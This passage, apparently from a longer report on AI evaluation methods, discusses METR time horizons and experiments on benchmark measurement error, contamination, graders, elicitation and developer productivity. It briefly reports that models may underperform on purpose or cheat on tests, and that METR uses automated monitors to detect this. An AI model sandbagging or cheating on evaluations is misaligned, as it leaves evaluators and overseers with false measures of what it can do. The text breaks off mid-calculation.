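Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86. With a slope of 1, the 99% horizon in this example would be 73 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no faults in the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were faulty and impossible to complete, no system could reach 99% at any length.

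### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A system with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, because AI systems usually complete the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

A system with a two-hour time horizon can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 systems. When a system attempted the same task repeatedly, all its results were the same in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. The length of a particular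 task is therefore not enough to tell whether retrying will help.

Joining many small tasks together also does not lengthen the horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In ADeLe's terms, joining the problems increases the volume but does not make any of them more demanding. METR looks for tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

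The scale uses the time a skilled newcomer would need, not an experienced employee. When METR tested AI systems on real changes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The systems' results fitted their horizons only when the researchers used the contractors' times. If this holds elsewhere, a job that takes an experienced employee one hour might count as a 5- to 18-hour task. The test tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

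### How much the estimates depend on the tasks

In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The estimates (in minutes) moved even though the systems had not changed:

| System | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
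| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates were within the old 95% intervals, which are wide. But the estimates fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, so the apparent gap between them grew. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the later GPT-4 version on the original tasks (four doublings) and 59 times as long on the revised tasks (almost six doublings).

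The revision also changed the estimated pace of progress:

| Systems included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changed partly because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, but this seems to explain little of the change in horizons. When it ran three systems on the revised tasks with both programs, each system's horizon differed by at most three minutes between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Every average score depends on the distribution of tasks, and measuring difficulty in human working time does not remove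 that dependence.

### The top of the scale

The revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. With the extra tasks, the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from about 11.5 times the lower end to 4.3 times. The interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a ratio of more than 12.

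In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. No task was longer than about 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval was outside the range of the test.

Near the top, a strong system fails few tasks, and precision falls as it does on any saturated test. The estimate also starts to depend on details that would hardly matter lower down. Barry's analysis shows this for Opus 4.6:

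| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of about 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Leave out the tasks that METR had made public | Falls to about 7 hours |
| Replace all failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes | Falls to about 9 hours |
| Count every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps falls by 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |

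The second row looks paradoxical because better results shorten the 50% horizon. The curve has only two parameters, so a few careless failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, which means it also falls more slowly on long tasks and crosses 50% later. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% earlier, although the 80% horizon almost doubles.

The fall in the first row comes almost entirely from a few RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks of this kind. METR therefore considers the results legitimate, but these few tasks still accounted for five of the 12 hours.

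Errors in the human times are a more general problem. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to include many whose lengths METR overestimated, just as the highest scores on a noisy exam tend to include some lucky ones. This would make the measured horizons of the strongest systems too long.

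### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the ceiling with new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results for public models, including time horizons and a capability index, the MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and others are more open-ended, including tests of judgement on which models did worse than on coding.

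Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon, meaning the length of tasks that models can complete, doubled about every 3.6 months. That rate gives about tenfold growth in a year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month doubling time in the original paper.

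Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but timing people on them is harder because each attempt takes a professional days or weeks. If METR's estimates of the new lengths are no more accurate than its earlier ones, a task it puts at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. The doubling time should be less sensitive to such errors than the horizons are. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

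Even an error at one end has a limited effect on the estimated doubling time. Suppose the leading horizon rises from 4 minutes to 12 hours in three years, which is about 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.8 months. If the later figure should have been 6 hours, there were about 6.5 doublings, or one every 5.5 months, so the doubling time is only about 15% longer.

An outside reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It allowed for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts, and task lengths that METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

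ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If METR had, the measured times for the harder tasks would be too short relative to those for the easier ones, and true progress would be faster than the trend suggests.

### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

Each doubling of human working time may not add the same difficulty for an AI system, even though every doubling takes up the same distance on the logarithmic axis of METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it does, using METR's results for 26 systems on the 228 revised tasks.

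Nguyen and Fithian started from a version of METR's curve in which all systems have the same slope, because Barry had found that it best predicted results on unseen task families. This version assumes difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that can rise at different rates but never fall. In their fuller model, each task's difficulty can also differ from what its length predicts. The model allows for similarities within task families and for the tendency of repeated attempts to give the same result.

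The fitted curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a typical 30-minute task was barely harder for these systems than a typical 2-minute task. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Two tenfold increases in time horizon could require very different improvements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the log-odds of success fall by 0.3 between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, and by 2.3 between 30-minute and five-hour tasks. A system with a 3-minute horizon would need to improve its log-odds by 0.3 to reach 30 minutes, which would raise its chance of success on a 3-minute task from 50% to 57%. To then reach five hours, it would need to improve by 2.3, which would raise its chance on a 30-minute task from 50% to 91%.

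To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on those families. Both of their models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, all the curves were nearly the same, so the reanalysis matters more for the history of progress than for the latest horizons.

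Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each system an ability score as well as a time horizon. After rescaling, the ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than the model's own horizons did. The straight line in METR's graph may therefore track general success on its tasks better than it tracks the length of task that a system can do half the time. An index of ability would avoid mislabelling general success as a time horizon, but it would have no natural unit, and having one is the main attraction of a time horizon.

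Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they point out that the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond the longest tasks in their data, which took about 30 hours. METR could then see a sudden jump in horizons without an unusual gain in ability, or a slowdown while ability kept rising at the same rate.

### Horizons outside software

METR has tried the method on other kinds of work. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems perceived images poorly. At those ratios, a system with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR nevertheless found similar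 exponential growth in horizons across domains.

The method works only where human time predicts success. METR found a weak relationship between the two for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues (2026) that found the same for a broad range of tasks from the labour market. Kwa mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid freelance programming jobs. Price should be a reasonable guide to working time, and Kwa does not know why it didn't predict success.

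The curve may still cross 50% in such cases, but the horizon becomes almost meaningless. Suppose a system's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 55%. With a slope of 1, its horizon grows by about 22%. With a slope of 0.1, where length hardly affects success, the same improvement makes the horizon more than seven times as long.

A software horizon therefore measures how difficult a task a system can manage in one area, and it contains little information about breadth. Models that do well in one category of benchmark tend to do well in others, so a system with a longer software horizon probably has longer horizons elsewhere. But the software figure does not show how much shorter those horizons are, and horizons in different domains can differ by a factor of 100.

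A separate time horizon for each domain would be more informative than a single horizon. Horizons measured in minutes have a true zero and a common unit, which most capability scores lack. But if an evaluator multiplies the horizons together to get a capability volume, which of two systems has the larger volume can still depend on whether the horizons are counted in minutes or, as on a logarithmic graph, in doublings.

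### What METR concedes and defends

Kwa accepts many of the criticisms and lists low precision, large differences between domains, tasks that need little background knowledge, and a set of tasks that is not clearly defined. METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but Kwa declines to say whether the true horizon was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Kwa also sees little point in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

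Critics also argue that developers can train for the test. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and that most of them were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning problems, which developers were already targeting. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Kwa largely concedes the point about training. Any task that software can score can also be used for training, so to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers use, which is hard.

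Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the overestimate is large. In Naam's comparison, 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. These projections were converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, not measured by METR, so the conversion could account for part of the gap.

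Kwa's main defence is that the long-run trend matters more than any single horizon. The original tasks ranged in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large timing errors would not change the doubling time much. Kwa also cites a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that METR could misjudge the acceleration in 2025 if it systematically over- or underestimated how long the longer tasks take, since most of them had no measured times.

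The trend has predicted the direction of progress better than its speed. Kwa and colleagues projected that systems would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week means 40 hours, 167 hours is only about two doublings away, or seven months at the latest rate. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a median of 24 hours for the end of the year was also too low.

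The meaning of a horizon of months is less clear. People usually do projects of that length together, with feedback along the way, whereas the tasks behind the original trend were self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works completely alone. Kwa notes that METR had no tasks with repeated human interaction, so it could not use its data to distinguish between the two.

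## Experiments on what moves a test score

METR's time horizons changed when it revised its tasks, although the systems were the same. Other parts of a test, such as the wording of the questions or the judge that marks the answers, can also move a score. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments that changed one part at a time and measured the effect on scores.

### The sample of items

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models answer 200 MMLU questions, with several wordings of the instructions and eight repetitions of each. Differences between the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score. At 85% accuracy, 200 questions give a standard error of about 2.5 points, and 800 questions would halve it.

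Messing then used these answers to simulate different test designs on the same budget. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as asking new questions until they ran out and then adding new wordings.

This error matters only if the evaluator wants to generalize beyond the benchmark. NIST's *New Report* summarizes a comparison of 22 language models by Keller and colleagues. On GPQA Diamond, they found wider intervals for generalized accuracy (over all similar questions) than for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

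### Randomness between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times, making 60,000 attempts in all. (Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word fragment.) Across ten runs with identical settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was typically 1 to 2 points, so an apparent improvement of 2 or 3 points between two single runs could easily be luck.

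At a temperature of 0, a model should always pick the most likely fragment, but the scores still varied. Tiny rounding differences in the computer can change one choice, and the agent may then take a different route. *WatchPoint* (2026) also used a temperature of 0, and 113 of its 980 web development tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so much of this variation doesn't appear in the overall score.

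The usual standard error includes the random variation between runs. Suppose a model always solves 70% of a large set of tasks, never solves 10%, and solves each of the other 20% half of the time. Its expected score is 80%. If an evaluator draws 500 tasks at random and runs each once, the standard error is 1.8 points. If the evaluator keeps repeating the same 500 tasks, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Averaging unlimited runs would remove this variation but reduce the standard error only to 1.5 points, because the 500 tasks might be unusually easy or hard.

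An interval based only on reruns is therefore too narrow for a claim about similar tasks. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, uses such intervals, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Wording and format

If the effects of wording were random and independent across items, they would average out. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, tested whether they do. They write the result on item *i* as

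φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + εᵢ,

where θᵢ is the model's average accuracy over all natural wordings of the question, *s*(*x*ᵢ) is the effect of the benchmark's wording and εᵢ is random error. With only one wording, the first two terms are impossible to separate. An accuracy of 70% with a wording effect of +5 points looks exactly like an accuracy of 75% with no effect. Benchmark writers also tend to phrase their questions in similar ways, so the effects may all push in the same direction.

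Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight kinds of task and compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its average over many rewordings. The original wording gave a systematically higher or lower score in 38 of the 56 pairings of model and task, by up to 15 points. No single correction would work, because the direction differed between models. On a rhyming task, for example, the original wording lowered the score of a Llama model but raised the scores of a Qwen and a Gemma model.

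GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were less sensitive, with a bias of at most 8 points, and the effect may be even smaller in current models. The estimates also depend on the rewordings, some of which were written by a language model. If it accidentally made a question clearer or harder, the resulting change in score would look like bias in the original question.

Messing found a much smaller effect on MMLU, where accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions. A fifth wording left out the request to answer with a letter, and many answers broke off early. Messing excluded that wording, but counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Some large "prompt effects" may therefore be failures to answer in the format the scoring software requires.

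### The grader

Even a multiple-choice test needs software to find the chosen option in the model's text. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) kept the models' answers fixed and changed only how the software treated answers it could not read. On MMAD, a test with images, one model scored 66% when the software matched such answers to an option and 44% when it counted them as no answer. On an easy test where the software could read nearly all the answers, the difference was about 1 point.

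Faults in the evaluation software can shift scores just as much. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that a popular evaluation program gave the official solutions to a mathematics benchmark a score of only about 70%. Running the official solutions through the grader is an easy way to find such a fault. Updates to the grading criteria can also change scores. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) applied new criteria to 800 stored airline-service simulations, and 77 results changed. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

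Evaluators often use a language model to judge free-text answers. The choice of judge hardly matters when the judge has a short reference answer to compare with. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), three judges re-marked 3,384 answers to web-search questions, and accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) attributes only 0.2% of the variance in its exam scores to the judge. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference, so the judges seem to have relied mostly on the official answer.

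Judges disagree much more when they have to decide whether an answer is good enough. Messing had three judges rate the safety of 141 answers from four models. Most of the answers were clearly safe, but the judges disagreed about borderline ones. The choice of judge and its interactions with the item and the prompt accounted for 73% of the variance in the average rating. When an evaluator uses only one judge on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance to differences in how harshly judges score.

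Changing the judge can shift scores without changing the ranking. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a judge from another model family gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents identically. Such a shift matters little for a leaderboard, but it could change which agents meet a regulator's fixed pass mark. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the judge's set-up on fixed answers and found that many individual verdicts could change while the total stayed almost the same, so a stable total doesn't show that the individual verdicts are reliable.

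Asking the same judge repeatedly reduces only its random error. That error can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judges scored the same answers 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in their scores was noise. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated verdicts add little when their errors are correlated. Stronger judges were less biased towards longer answers or answers in a particular position, but some bias remained.

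### Wrong answer keys

A grader can apply the answer key perfectly and still mark a right answer wrong if the key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. They added a ceiling *d* to the three-parameter model:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

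The ceiling is the probability that an extremely able model gives the answer in the key. It should be close to 1 for a sound item, however difficult. If the key is wrong, stronger models may agree with it less often than weaker ones. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the models' abilities from items on which better models generally do better.
2. Fit two curves to each item, one with a ceiling of 1 and one with a ceiling of 0.
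3. Flag the item if the second curve fits better.

The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could analyse. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer key. In one case, the preferred answer to a question about Japanese business etiquette included the false claim that people expect women to lead meetings. The method flagged less than 1% of items in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, 4% in GPQA Diamond, and 32% in one set of chat questions that pairs a short preferred answer with a longer one containing an error.

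These figures depend on GPT-5.4, which judged whether each key was right. It judged that 81% of all flagged items had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Because far more items were unflagged, the method would still miss roughly two in five of the bad items at these rates. It can also flag a correct key if strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore use it to choose items for people to review.

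Wrong answer keys lower the scores of good models and shrink the differences between them. Suppose a test has two options per item and 10% of its keys are wrong. If the key errors are unrelated to which items the models get wrong, a model that answers 95% of items correctly scores 86%, and one that answers 85% correctly scores 78%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and adding more items from the same source would not restore it.

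A model that agrees with wrong answer keys unusually often may have seen them in training. Land and Bikel found one such model, which developers use to rate other models' answers. It agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. They could not inspect its training data, so they treat this as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

### Test items in the training data

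To measure the effect of such contamination, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and rose close to the maximum at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero because the models had memorised the solutions. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost no mathematics without contamination, so larger models might learn more from the same copies.

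Training data can also contain a test problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one equivalent of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. Standard filters, which look for matching strings of text, together removed only about 11% of the equivalents for the harder test and 0.6% for MBPP.

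In one experiment, researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. It did not rise on a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so the comparison is weak. At a more realistic rate of four reworded problems per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the worked solutions for the main experiment, so part of the 20-point gain could come from learning its way of reasoning.

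Because the gain extends to unseen problems, keeping a test's items secret would not prevent it. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the general point that secrecy stops a developer from fitting the particular items, but not from fitting the kind of item the test contains. *CleanScore* (2026) describes how an outsider can look for inflation by comparing a model's results with those of reference models on other benchmarks. But a model that does unusually well on one benchmark may simply be strong in that area.

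### Elicitation

Evaluators who want to know the most that a model can do, for example when they test for dangerous abilities, have to find the conditions that bring out its best performance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with a larger computing budget than usual, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The models could submit answers repeatedly, and software summarised the earlier part of any session that became too long.

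| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
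| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column spreads each gain evenly over the increase in budget on a logarithmic scale. TerminalBench's budget rose by only 37%, so its gain of 1.3 points is weak evidence that a larger budget would add little. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 problems.

To judge how much remains undiscovered, McFadyen and colleagues look at the slope at the largest budget:

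*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the score and "cap" is the largest budget tested. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 41.5% with 10 million, the slope is about 5 points per tenfold increase. They count anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. All six models on TerminalBench, and all ten on a set of cybersecurity challenges, were above that level at the cap. A steep slope is good evidence that a larger budget would reveal more. A flat one shows only that more of the same kind of effort does not help, since failure under every condition tried does not prove inability.

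Repeated submissions added 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without this feedback. For both figures, an attempt counted as a success if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

Newer models solved harder tasks with the large budgets and solved them more consistently. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress from one generation to the next.

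Tools and further training can matter even more than the budget. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. They also tested Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding. With the scaffold from that training and the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks and Qwen3-32B solved 23.9%. At a temperature of 0, DeepSWE-preview solved 19.2% and Qwen3-32B solved 22.3%, so an evaluator who used only that setting would have concluded that the extra training did not help.

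These results are hard to attribute to a single cause. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), scaffolds that scored higher on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 also used more computing, so the better scores could come from the extra computing or from how the scaffolds used it. A higher score after fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task) could mean that the training taught the model a new ability or brought out one it already had. Models may also underperform on purpose, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for this as well as for cheating.

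Searching for the best conditions can also overstate what a model can do. If an evaluator tries 27 equally good prompts, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 2 points too high on average. Retesting the winning prompt on new items removes this error.

### An error budget

An error budget lists the size of each error and combines them. Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 items, so the error from sampling is 1.8 points, and the choice of prompt adds an error of 3 points. The total is

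√(1.8² + 3²) = 3.5 points.

With 50,000 items, the sampling error falls to 0.2 points, but the total error is still 3.0 points. Using nine prompts would reduce the error from the prompt to 3/√9 = 1 point, if the prompts are independent draws from the same range of wordings. The table also includes the case where a language model has to judge the answers and the choice of judge adds an error of 2 points.

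| Design | Items | Prompt | Judge | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one prompt, no judge | 1.8 | 3.0 | – | 3.5 |
| 50,000 items, one prompt, no judge | 0.2 | 3.0 | – | 3.0 |
| 500 items, nine prompts, no judge | 1.8 | 1.0 | – | 2.0 |
| 500 items, nine prompts, one judge | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 500 items, nine prompts, four judges | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Running nine prompts on 500 items takes 4,500 answers and gives a smaller error than 50,000 answers to a single prompt. The right mix differs from test to test, so Messing recommends a small pilot that varies everything at once to find the largest source of error.

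Messing also showed that ignoring this can make confidence intervals too narrow. Three judges, using five prompts each, scored 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt served as the true value. With 100 comparisons, a standard 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained that value about as often as it should. With 2,000 comparisons, it did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had shrunk around the result of that one judge and prompt.

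Some errors do not belong under the square root at all, because they are biases that neither more items nor more prompts would average out:

| What reduces the error | Sources |
|---|---|
| More items | Choice of items; randomness between runs (more runs also reduce this part) |
| Varying the conditions | Wording and format of the prompt; scaffold; computing budget; differences between judges |
| Outside information | Wrong answer keys; test items in the training data; biases that all judges share; abilities that no tested method brings out |

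For the last group, an evaluator needs something other than more scores, such as experts to check the answer keys, access to the training data, or people to grade a sample of the answers. If contamination adds 4 points to the score in the last design of the error budget, the typical error rises from 2.3 to 4.6 points, but the calculated interval does not change.

### Clustered bootstrapping

An evaluator who asks each question in several wordings cannot treat every answer as independent. Suppose 500 questions with 20 wordings each give 10,000 answers, of which 80% are right. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.4 points. But if the model gets each question right in every wording or wrong in every wording, there are only 500 independent results, and the standard error is 1.8 points.

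Jo and Wilson handle this with a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole questions:

1. Average the model's results over all the wordings of each question.
2. Draw 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keep each question's wordings together.
3. Calculate the average score of this new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Report the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these averages as the 95% interval.

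The spread of the resampled averages shows how much the score would change with a different set of questions. The method requires no formula for the variance, and it works whether the results on different wordings of a question agree completely, partly or not at all.

Resampling the questions assumes that they are independent. If all 500 questions use the same 20 instructions, an instruction that lowers the score on every question will affect every resampled set in the same way. The evaluator should then resample the instructions as well as the questions. With only one instruction there is nothing to resample, so the interval would not include the 3-point error in the example above.

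## Comparing test scores with work outside the test and with training loss

To find out whether a test score carries over to other work, an evaluator has to compare it with results on that work. METR (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from open-source software projects. On the benchmark, an AI system's change to the code (a "patch") succeeds if it passes a set of automated tests. In the projects, a maintainer reads each patch and decides whether to merge it into the main code.

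### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR paid four active maintainers to review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The patches came from three projects that account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

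With this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automatic tests (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers would merge its patches on 25%, the adjusted rate is 25%/0.68, or 37%, and the gap is 23 points.

The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its standard error is about 7 points, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. If the true figure were 61% or 75%, the gap in the example would be 19 or 27 points, so the conclusion would still hold.

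METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This could understate the models' performance, because OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict. Developers wrote them to check one specific change, not to accept every valid solution. But when the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, they found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

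Some of the patches the maintainers rejected failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Breadth depends on what counts as success, so these models were less broad by the maintainers' criteria than by the benchmark's. Adding more tasks with automatic tests would not close that gap.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. Newer models may also do better. The study gives only weak evidence about whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, and the difference shrank to 4.1 ± 12.1 when METR included only models that were leading when released.

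### Does AI save developers time?

Even an acceptable patch saves no time if checking it takes longer than writing it by hand. In an update on its productivity research, METR (2026) compares two controlled trials that measured working time. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

| Trial | Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
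|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first result surprised many people, since the best models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and instructing the AI and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the result is usable with probability *p*, and the developer otherwise starts again by hand, the expected time in minutes is

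20 + 60(1 − *p*).

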